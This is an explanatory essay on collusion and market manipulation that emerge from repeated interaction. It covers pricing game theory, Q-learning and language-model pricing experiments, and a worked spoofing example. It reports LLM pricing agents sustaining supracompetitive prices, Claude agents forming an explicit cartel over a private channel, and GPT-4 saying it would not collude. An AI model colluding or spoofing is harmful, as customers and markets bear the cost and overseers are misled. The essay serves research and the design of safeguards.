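# Prohibiting strategies that emerge from repeated interaction: collusion, market manipulation and escalation

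## How can permitted moves add up to a forbidden strategy?

Conduct can be harmful even when no single act in it is. In what economists call collusion, two sellers can keep prices high because each expects the other to answer a price cut with a price war. In market manipulation, a trader can mislead a market through a series of orders that the exchange would accept individually. In escalation, rivals can move towards conflict through steps that each look like a reasonable reply to the last. In all these cases the harm comes from how agents respond to one another over time, so an inspector who looks at one move at a time finds nothing to object to.

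US law has banned price-fixing agreements between sellers for well over a century. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern, consider raising their prices together and drop the idea because it is illegal. Programs that learn prices by trial and error can reach higher prices without such a conversation, and automated pricing was already common a decade ago. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Anyone who designs such programs, or the marketplace they trade in, has to ask how to forbid a pattern of mutual response when every move in it is allowed. Prices are a good place to start because the reader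 can follow the whole mechanism with a pocket calculator.

### Two sellers, one period

Calvano and colleagues set up a model market that Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, describe as the standard benchmark for research on collusion by algorithms. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, and every potential customer then buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2, or buys nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

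q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of each product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When μ is small, a slight difference in price moves many of them. Economists call this a logit model. Seller 1 earns a profit of

π₁ = (p₁ − c) q₁

where c is the cost of one unit. The usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. Profits below are per unit of market size, so a profit of 0.223 means 223 in a market of 1,000 potential customers.

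An action is one move in one period, which here means one price. Suppose the market opens only once. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more from the customers it keeps and loses the margin p − c on those who leave. The gain and the loss balance when

p − c = μ / (1 − q)

If both sellers meet this condition, neither can gain by changing only its own price. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and Nisan and Zerah note that this market has exactly one. Each seller charges 1.473 and serves 47.1 percent of potential customers, which meets the condition because 0.25 / (1 − 0.471) is 0.473. This competitive price is well above cost because the products differ, and customers who prefer one will pay a little extra for it.

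An owner of both products would charge more, since a customer who switches from one to the other is not lost. The condition becomes p − c = μ / (1 − 2q), which gives the monopoly price, about 1.925. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, uses the same two benchmarks in a market where language models set the prices. Nisan and Zerah point out that the monopoly price would have no upper limit if customers did not have the option of buying nothing.

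When two sellers both charge 1.925, each earns one and a half times as much as when both charge 1.473. But each then has a reason to cut its price, because the most profitable price for a single period against a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66.

| Situation | Price | Share of customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers competitive | 1.473 each | 47.1% each | 0.223 each |
| Both sellers at the monopoly price | 1.925 each | 36.5% each | 0.337 each |
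| One undercuts: the undercutter | 1.66 | 62.2% | 0.412 |
| One undercuts: the other seller | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.201 |

The undercutter gains about 0.074, and its rival earns less than it would have under competition. So if the market opens only once, neither seller can rely on the other to charge 1.925.

### The same market, again and again

Real sellers meet every day, so they are playing a repeated game, in which the same one-period game is played many times by players who can react to what happened before. Each player chooses a strategy, which computer scientists call a policy. It is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. In a simple example from Calvano and colleagues, each of two programs chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible histories, so a strategy is a list of 225 prices.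 Once both sellers settle on constant prices, each uses only one entry in its list.

The players also weight next period's profit relative to this period's by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, a seller cares only about this period's profit. At δ = 0.95, the baseline value Calvano and colleagues use, a profit of 1 next period is worth 0.95 now.

Now consider a simple strategy that Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives as an example. Start at the high price. Keep charging it as long as nobody has ever charged less. If anybody ever has, charge the competitive price from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. When both sellers follow it, each faces a choice between staying at 1.925 for good and taking one good period followed by competition for ever. Write M for the monopoly profit, N for the competitive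 profit and D for the profit from the best undercut. Then

staying is worth M + δM + δ²M + … = M / (1 − δ)

undercutting is worth D + δN / (1 − δ)

and staying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N) = (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent, which agrees with the 0.39 here. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, staying is worth 6.75 and undercutting 4.65. At δ = 0.3, staying is worth only 0.48 against 0.51 for undercutting, so the threat fails. The threshold is not demanding, because the threat fails only if a seller values tomorrow's profit at less than about two fifths of today's, and sellers who change their prices daily or hourly have discount factors very near 1.

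The threat is also credible, because neither seller would gain by refusing to carry out the punishment. Once either has undercut, both charge 1.473, which is each one's best reply to the other. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when, after every history, no player would gain by deviating alone.

When both sellers use trigger strategies, each prefers to keep charging 1.925, so neither undercuts and neither punishes. An outside observer sees only a price of 1.925 in every period, which each seller may lawfully choose on its own. The threat of punishment holds the price up, but it is never carried out and so doesn't appear in the record. Two sellers that each charge 1.925 whatever the rival does, perhaps because nobody has updated the price, would produce an identical record. But either of them could switch to 1.66 and collect 0.412 in every period without any reaction, so a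 seller that optimised its price well would stop charging 1.925. Under the trigger strategies, the same seller would keep charging 1.925 because the punishment would outweigh the gain from undercutting.

This clean record depends on each seller seeing the other's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) notes that when sellers cannot observe one another well, punishment can start even though nobody has cheated, and the record then contains price wars.

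### The folk theorem

Sellers can sustain many prices besides the monopoly price of 1.925 by making the same threat to return to 1.473. Two sellers can sustain a price of 1.70 this way once δ exceeds about 0.17, and prices between 1.70 and 1.925 have thresholds between 0.17 and the threshold for the monopoly price. At δ = 0.95, every price from the competitive to the monopoly level is an equilibrium outcome. This includes the competitive price itself, since two sellers who always charge 1.473 have no reason to change.

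The general result is known as the folk theorem, because game theorists passed it around in the 1950s before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version that matters most here. It concerns average payoffs per period. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some pattern of play, possibly a rotating one, would produce it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player down when the player replies as well as possible. In the pricing example, if sellers may go as low as cost, a rival who prices at 1 can hold the other seller to a profit of about 0.069. For two players the theorem then runs as follows: for every feasible combination that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs, there is a level of patience above which some subgame-perfect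 equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly those payoffs. ("Exactly" supposes that the players can coordinate on a shared random signal. Without one they can come as close as they like.)

The conditions deserve attention, since each is a place where a designer might intervene:

- The players must be patient, and how patient depends on the outcome they want to sustain.
- They must be able to observe one another's past actions.
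- There must be no last period that everybody can foresee. If both sellers know that the market closes after period 12, they will compete in period 12, because no future remains to threaten. Period 11 then has no threat behind it either, and the reasoning runs back to the start.
- With three or more players, payoffs must be able to vary independently enough that those who carry out a punishment can earn a reward for it. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff, and there no amount of patience sustains an average below the 1/4 of a one-period equilibrium, although the minimax payoff is lower.

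Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a long game with a known end can come close to any of the outcomes possible in a game without one, if each of two players sees even a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning that it follows some fixed rule instead of maximising profit. A designer should therefore not rely on an expiry date to stop a pair of pricing programs from colluding.

The theorem covers more outcomes than the grim trigger can support, because a threat to return to competition only supports outcomes that both sellers prefer to competition. Sellers can support other outcomes by threatening a harsher punishment, which holds a cheat's profit below the competitive level for a while and then ends. The general theory of such punishments bears on what a trainer can rule out. Costs, demand and patience do not determine the price in a repeated market, so someone who knows all three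 still cannot predict whether the sellers will compete or collude.

*The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* (Farrell, 2023) stresses a second gap. The theorem assumes that the players already have an understanding and concerns only whether they stick to it. In Farrell's example, two sellers both use triggers but set them at $100 and $101. The second seller takes the first one's $100 as cheating, and a price war starts after the first period. Farrell suspects that reaching a common understanding is usually harder than keeping it, and that repeated-game theory therefore predicts a danger of shared monopoly in too many markets. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning programs can reach such an understanding without talking.

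### Cooperation that outsiders welcome

The argument so far doesn't depend on the conduct being bad. Suppose two fishing crews share a bay. If both hold back, each earns 1. If both overfish, each earns 0. If only one overfishes, it earns 2 and the other earns −1. By the same inequality, the patience they need to cooperate is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 1/2, and the same grim trigger preserves the fish stock. Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with this threshold, where the players never cooperate below 1/2 but can at 1/2.

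The crews and the sellers use the same kind of strategy, backed by the same kind of threat, but different outsiders have a stake in the result. The usual measure of customer benefit in a logit market is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. When the price rises from 1.473 to 1.925, this measure falls by 0.388, from 0.715 to 0.327, while the two sellers together gain 0.229. Customers lose more than the sellers gain partly because the share who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent. In the bay there is no such loss, and people who eat fish next year are better off.

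A remedy that stripped agents of all memory of one another would stop the sellers from colluding, but it would also ruin the bay. Nisan and Zerah observe in passing that cooperation between agents is bad in their market but might be something to design for elsewhere. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the people outside the game, because no property of the strategy alone separates them.

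### High prices without collusion

A high price can also have causes that involve no threat. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive, whatever its cause. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing, and compares it to a contract that the parties enforce themselves. By that definition, a government that imposes a price floor creates supracompetitive prices without collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly treats collusion as one kind of anti-competitive pricing by algorithms, in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains the prices.

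Bad learning is a more awkward cause of high prices than a price floor because it can look just like collusion from outside. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, whose programs chose quantities instead of prices. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. A seller without memory cannot punish, and a seller with no concern for the future (δ = 0) cannot be deterred by punishment, so threats cannot have kept those prices high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes how this error can arise in newer methods. A program finds that high prices are profitable in the situations it encounters and comes to charge them much more widely, without having learned any response to a rival's price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report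 a similar result in the two-seller market, where prices stayed high and tests of the programs found no working punishment mechanism.

A seller can also profit without reacting to anybody. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that, in a logit market with a low competitive price, a seller who draws each price at random does well against any rival from a large class of learning algorithms.

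Ordinary reactions between sellers can also keep prices up. Farrell revives an argument that the lawyer Donald Turner made in 1962: a seller expects rivals to answer a price cut because the cut takes their customers, and this expectation alone makes cutting less attractive. In a market of three equal sellers with 990 units each, one makes a price cut that would double its sales if its rivals did not respond. If each rival responds just enough to win back what it lost, drawing evenly on the other two sellers, the first seller keeps 495 of its 990 extra units. With a hundred equal sellers, it would keep 980. Prices in the three-seller market may therefore settle above the one-period level without any seller threatening another.

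Researchers summarise such outcomes with a collusion index, which runs from 0 at the competitive outcome to 1 at the monopoly outcome. Calvano and colleagues calculate it as average profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do the same with prices. The two versions can differ considerably. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price index is 0.50 and the profit index is 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The name "collusion index" is a little misleading because the index measures only how high profits or prices are, so two sellers with no memory of past prices can score 1 if each is programmed to charge the monopoly price.

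### What should the designer forbid?

A limit on the price is the easiest rule to write, and it would help customers whatever the cause of the high price. Its weakness is that whoever sets the limit must know costs and demand, and must keep track of them as they change. For example, 1.925 is the monopoly price when two sellers each have a unit cost of 1, but they would charge the same price in honest competition if their unit cost were 1.53.

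Banning the threat comes closer to what Harrington means by collusion. But the threat consists of unused responses in a seller's strategy, and cutting a price in response to a rival's cut is also normal competition. A poorly designed rule against retaliation would protect high prices by making it risky to respond to a discounter. Farrell distinguishes a competitive response to a price the rival still charges from a punishment for a price the rival no longer charges. This helps in principle, but when both sellers reprice every few seconds, telling the two apart would take some effort.

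The designer could instead target the harm to outsiders, the 0.388 that customers lose. This would catch the sellers and not the fishing crews, but it would also catch sellers who are merely bad at learning and sellers who react to one another in Turner's way. It also requires an estimate of what customers would have had under competition. And it doesn't settle whom to correct, because each seller in the trigger equilibrium had no better price to charge, given what the other would do.

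## Do learning agents arrive at collusion on their own?

Farrell doubts that sellers who never talk will often reach a common understanding. Pricing programs are a good way to test this because a researcher can run the same market thousands of times, look up every entry in each program's strategy, and force a program to make a move its strategy would not have produced to see how its rival responds.

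### How a pricing program learns

The best-known experiments use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each history and one column for each price it can charge. With the 225 histories and 15 prices of the earlier example, the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the program's total discounted profit if it charges that price after that history and prices as well as it can from then on. At the end of a period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

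new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new row)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the row it moves to is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94) = 5.036.

The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in its current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because it cannot learn about prices it never tries. All of its choices are random at the start, and the random share then falls on a fixed schedule. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, that share is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million.

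The rival's last price is part of the label on each row, but its reactions affect the program only through profits, because the formula has no term for a rival. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it explores enough, but this isn't guaranteed when two learn together, because each is learning about a rival that is also changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run the programs to find out what they would learn.

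### The forced price cut

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 rows for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions reached that point. Depending on the combination, the programs captured between 70 and 90 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, with 85 percent in the setting the researchers studied in detail. That share fell to 64 percent with three sellers, 56 percent with four, and 71 percent when one of two sellers had a quarter of the other's unit cost.

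To check whether these profits came from punishment or bad learning, the researchers took programs that had finished learning and forced one of them, for a single period, to charge the most profitable price given its rival's current price. Then they let both programs follow their learned strategies again.

In sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a price cut, whether large or small, by dropping its own price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low, on average just above its rival's, and the two then raised their prices together. Most price wars ended within five to seven periods. Starting one cost a program 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and across all sessions the punishment made the cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. After small cuts, both prices fell below the level of the original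 cut, which would be odd if the programs were simply drifting back to their earlier prices.

The researchers never saw the programs learn a grim trigger, a strategy that answers any departure from a high price with endless punishment. Programs that experiment will sooner or later make such a departure by accident, and a grim trigger would then leave them stuck at low prices. Instead, in 92 percent of sessions, the pair learned to return to its usual prices from all 225 possible histories.

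Two control experiments support this reading. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Programs with memory but little patience also did poorly. At δ = 0.35 the profit index fell to 0.16, and 0.12 of that could arise because the grid of 15 prices did not include the exact competitive price. Contrary to theory, the index rose slightly as δ fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also changes how quickly the programs replace old estimates.

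The experiment answers Farrell's doubt for one kind of program in one kind of market, and those programs learned very slowly. With mid-range learning rates and exploration schedules, they needed about 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years if they set one price an hour.

### Sellers that run on language models

A language model is already trained before it sets its first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each seller in the same two-seller market. In every period, the model received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself one period earlier. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. It did not know the demand formula or what kind of rival it faced, and it could communicate only through prices.

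The researchers compared two wordings of the instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told it to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested risky or aggressive options for gathering data, and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither asked for high prices or retaliation.

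The researchers ran each wording 21 times, for 300 periods each time. Prices ended above the competitive price of 1.473 with both wordings. With the second, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, a price index of 0.48. With the first, they were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.925, and total profit came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first wording consistently answered yes when asked whether undercutting the competitor would increase sales, so the difference did not come from what the agents knew.

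Fish and colleagues repeated the first wording in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged 1.79, an index of 0.70. The result does not hold for every model. When Garra ran both wordings on DeepSeek-V3.1, the first again produced higher prices than the second. But only one run in twenty passed the monopoly price, and prices under the second wording ended below the competitive price on average.

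Whether agents collude also depends on how a firm connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products. Agents that read the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price each period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. When agents instead read a summary of their own profits and set the probability of charging each price every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

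### Planting a plan

Unlike Q-learners, language models write down plans that researchers can read. But a plan may have little to do with the price that follows it, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection by changing the plans.

The researchers reset each of the 42 finished runs to an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th. They replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid sharp price drops that could set off a price war. The three sentences they used came from plans that agents had written in the original runs. They then compared the agent's next price with the price it had originally set in that period.

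Over 3,024 trials, one planted sentence in one period raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. The researchers had also deleted the agent's other notes, which might have moved the price. But the content of the sentence must matter, because the price fell by 0.038 when they deleted the same notes and planted sentences about undercutting.

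The effect was also larger for agents with the second wording (0.058) than the first (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the first wording already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when they don't write about them. Explicit mentions of price wars were rare (239 of about 88,000 sentences), so this experiment shows one cause of high prices, but there may be others.

If the agents punished price cuts, they seem to have done so only weakly. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on its own and its rival's price in the previous period. Under the first wording, an agent's price fell by about 0.10 for every 1.00 drop in its rival's, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. Under the second wording, the reaction to the rival was only 0.02. The direction of these reactions fits a scheme of rewards and punishments,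 but their size counts against it. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.66 for a single period, gaining 0.074. At the estimated rates, the rival's price would drop by 0.027 in the next period and by about half as much in each period after that. This would cost the undercutter around 0.026 in total, roughly a third of its gain. The rival may react more strongly to a large cut than to the small movements that make up most of the data. On these estimates, though, the price war that the agents wrote plans to avoid would have been very mild.

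### Mixed markets

Most of these experiments match a program against a copy of itself, which may make coordination unrealistically easy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used markets of four sellers run by the cheapest current models from four providers, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models got 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

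| Who runs the four sellers | Price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

A profit index can be low even when sellers aren't competing. GPT's was negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left, which is bad for everybody. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

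The prices sellers settle on seem to depend heavily on their opening price. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell over the first 30 periods or so, and then the Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit.

The seller that kept the price up also did not gain the most. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and earned more, by 28 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. An effective threat to answer undercutting with a price cut would have stopped this. But after period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 percent. Fish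 and colleagues found a similar split when they paired agents given their two different wordings. The agent with the first wording charged more but earned less than the agent with the second.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested other differences between sellers. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. When two agents were told to maximise profit over a long horizon, their prices ended 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one of the two had a short horizon instead, and to 7 percent when one had less access to the rival's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learner, it was 8 percent if the Q-learner was still learning and 2 percent if it was not. But when a larger and a smaller version of the model were paired, prices were still 21 percent above the competitive level, with the larger one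 leading and the smaller one following.

The number of sellers had an uneven effect. Three patient agents reached 36 percent, a higher figure than for two, while four reached 11 percent and five reached 3 percent. A regulator who wants diversity among pricing agents should consider how the agents differ, because in these experiments differences in horizon and information reliably lowered prices, but a mix of suppliers or model sizes did not.

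However, when Fish and colleagues changed their second wording to tell agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, prices barely changed (1.685 against 1.689), though the agents wrote about price wars more often. So a firm cannot count on such an instruction to have the effect that a lower discount factor has in theory.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a pricing experiment with the company's Claude models. Three to eight agents, each with the goal of maximising its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had formed an ordinary cartel, with an explicit agreement on minimum prices. Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to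 the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. The matching alone is weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs and similar goods would also end up at equal prices if they competed hard. Prices well above cost would be stronger evidence of collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost they were.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The main evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied German petrol stations as pricing software spread. The most telling comparison is between local markets with two competing stations, where, as Lee summarises the study, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts the rise at almost a third of the earlier margin.

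This pattern rules out the simple innocent explanation that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. If that were the cause, a station should have gained from the software whether or not its neighbour had it too. The increase somehow depends on neighbouring stations both using such software.

Margins alone are not enough to identify the cause. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, matched each other's prices quickly, as Turner described in 1962, or been poor at finding profitable cuts. Stations also choose when to adopt the software, and two neighbours may both buy it while local conditions are changing for other reasons.

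The timing doesn't fit the Q-learning experiments either. Margins climbed over about two years and prices changed about once an hour, which gives some 17,500 periods, about a fiftieth of what the Q-learners needed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that human petrol sellers in an earlier study took a similar time to learn to coordinate, so the stations' managers could have done some of the learning. The study of these stations is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in practice, but it doesn't show whether the software learned a threat on its own.

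### Learned threats or poor exploration?

Some researchers doubt that even the laboratory programs learned to use threats. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (*Artificial Collusion*) argue that programs that have explored too little can set prices that only look collusive.

For example, suppose a Q-learner last tried undercutting when its rival was still choosing prices at random, and earned little. The estimate in its table for undercutting is now too low. As exploration fades, the program stops trying the cut, so the estimate never changes and the program keeps charging a high price although a lower one would earn more. If its rival makes the same mistake, both prices stay high without any threat of punishment for undercutting.

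Several results from Calvano and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this account. Profits in their experiments tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively, the reverse of what the theory of poor exploration would predict. Combinations of learning rate and exploration that produced harsher punishments also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. For every combination, the average loss from not playing the best reply was small, at most 1.2 percent.

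*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence that learning agents collude. Its Q-learners observe whether demand is high or low before they set a price. Undercutting is more profitable in a boom, so theory predicts that moderately patient colluders will have to lower their prices in booms but keep them fairly high in downturns. The Q-learners did this. It is hard to see why programs that had merely failed to explore would make the same adjustment.

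But in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied in detail, only about half of the sessions ended with each program playing an exact best reply to the other. The programs very rarely had a best reply after every possible history, so their threats to punish were seldom credible in the strict sense of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Experiments with other learning methods give the critics more evidence. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* replaces the Q-learner's table with neural networks, using a method called soft actor-critic that learns about many similar prices at once. This reduced the learning time to about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly prices. The programs captured about 30 percent of the possible extra profit on average. When each program in turn was forced to cut its price for one period, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable in 36 percent of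 cases.

That figure needs care because the share of unprofitable cuts was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from a cut anyway. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of a threat only when prices are high. In the 64 percent of cases where the cut was profitable, it usually added only hundredths of a percent to profit over 100 periods. Even a cut from the monopoly price that met no response would add only about 0.22 percent, because the measure spreads one period's gain over 100.

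In the same study a different method, proximal policy optimisation, earned more than 80 percent of the possible extra profit within about 5,000 periods. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, without any punishment. Bichler and colleagues found that their version of this method moved towards competitive prices, so the details of the set-up can reverse the result. They also tested a learner called UCB, which uses only its own past profits. Two UCB sellers of identical products kept their prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. Either could have gained a great deal by changing its strategy, so this is the kind of mistake that the critics describe.

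Den Boer and his co-authors also question why a firm would let a Q-learner set its prices if a smarter rival could exploit it, or if the firm could earn more by pricing in some other way. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* replies by taking the choice of software as given, and notes that den Boer and his co-authors found cases in which using a learning algorithm is a stable choice, for example when firms are patient or the programs learn quickly. Language models strengthen this reply, since a firm can buy one ready-made and use it from the first day. But whether language models use threats is less clear than for Q-learners, given the weak reactions that both Fish and colleagues and Lee measured.

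The evidence favours Calvano and colleagues' view that the programs in their experiment learned to collude. They forced a program to cut its price, saw it punished, and found that prices fell when punishment was impossible. The critics are right that this does not show that every program charging a high price is colluding.

### Why the remedy depends on the answer

If threats hold the price up, teaching the programs to optimise better will not lower it, because each is already close to its best reply. More exploration could even raise prices, as it tended to do among the Q-learners. A designer would have to make the threats harder to learn or carry out. The designer could restrict what a program sees of its rival's past prices, or use a learning rule that provably cannot produce collusion, if a suitable one exists.

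If prices are high because the programs explore poorly, restricting what they can see may achieve nothing, since they were not reacting to each other. Better learning would then lower prices, and firms would have a reason to pay for it because each could earn more by undercutting the others. A new competitor could also take customers from the high-priced sellers without setting off a price war. Competition might therefore correct such a market in time, but it would not tend to correct one where the threat of retaliation deters undercutting.

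Unlike Q-learners, language models take written instructions, and the wording of an instruction can change the price they set, whether or not there is a threat behind it. An instruction not to collude is therefore worth testing, but an owner will learn little by asking the model about its intentions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said that it would not.

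A designer therefore has to find out which problem a given set of programs has, and cannot do so from the price. Knowing the algorithm may not be enough either. The soft actor-critic programs differed only in their random starting points, yet not all of them learned to punish a price cut.

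## How does market manipulation arise from lawful orders?

In market manipulation, the exchange logs every harmful move, whereas two sellers who keep prices high by threat leave a record of ordinary prices because neither carries out the threat. The form of manipulation that researchers have studied most is spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they execute.

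### A false signal in the order book

Most stock exchanges use a limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell some number of shares at a stated price or better. It waits in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. The best bid is the highest price offered by a waiting buyer, the best ask is the lowest price asked by a waiting seller, and the spread is the gap between them. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once at the best waiting price. Market makers keep limit orders in the book both to buy and to sell. They earn the spread but risk holding shares when the price moves.

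Traders can see how many shares are waiting on each side, and they react to it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the tilt of the book as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b and V_a are the numbers of shares at the best bid and the best ask. They call the book buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. In a buy-heavy book, traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. In Nasdaq data for Intel shares from April 2023, a sell order at the best ask had a 1.6 percent chance of trading within one second when the book was sell-heavy, and 5.6 percent when it was buy-heavy.

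Suppose a trader wants to sell some Intel shares at the ask. The best bid is $30.00 for 200 shares and the best ask is $30.01 for 600, so ω is −0.5 and the book is sell-heavy. If it stays that way, a sell order that waits two seconds has about a 3.1 percent chance of trading. The trader could instead do the following:

1. Place an order to buy 1,400 shares at $30.00. The tilt rises to (1,600 − 600) / 2,200 = 0.45, which is buy-heavy.
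2. Cancel that order after one second.
3. Place the sell order at $30.01 while other traders are still reacting to the apparent demand.

The sell order now has a 5.6 percent chance of trading in the remaining second. The trader risks having the buy order filled in the first second, because a buy order in a sell-heavy book has about a 5 percent chance of trading.

Anyone may bid for 1,400 shares, cancel a bid or offer shares at the ask, but the order of these moves can mislead. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gives an example of spoofing in eight moves: a purchase, three bids just below the best price, a sale and three cancellations. The same eight moves in a different order would not be spoofing. Purpose also matters, because a fund that really wanted 1,400 shares, read bad news a second later and decided to sell would leave exactly the same record as one that used the bid, cancellation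 and offer to mislead.

Honest traders also cancel most of their orders. When the order book for Apple shares was balanced, Cartea and colleagues counted 7.0 new buy orders and 6.0 cancellations per second. A market maker has to withdraw its quotes whenever the price moves, or faster traders will trade against the outdated ones. A rule against cancelling would therefore affect most of the market. Outsiders cannot reconstruct a trader's sequence of orders because public data do not show which orders belong to the same trader. An exchange can, but a manipulator may place the misleading order on one exchange and trade on another. Unlike the decisive moves in collusion, those in spoofing are available to an inspector, but they are mixed in with many similar, innocent ones.

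### Learning to manipulate from profit alone

In an early study, *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard gave their agents spoofing as a ready-made action and studied what encouraged them to use it. Later researchers gave agents only ordinary actions.

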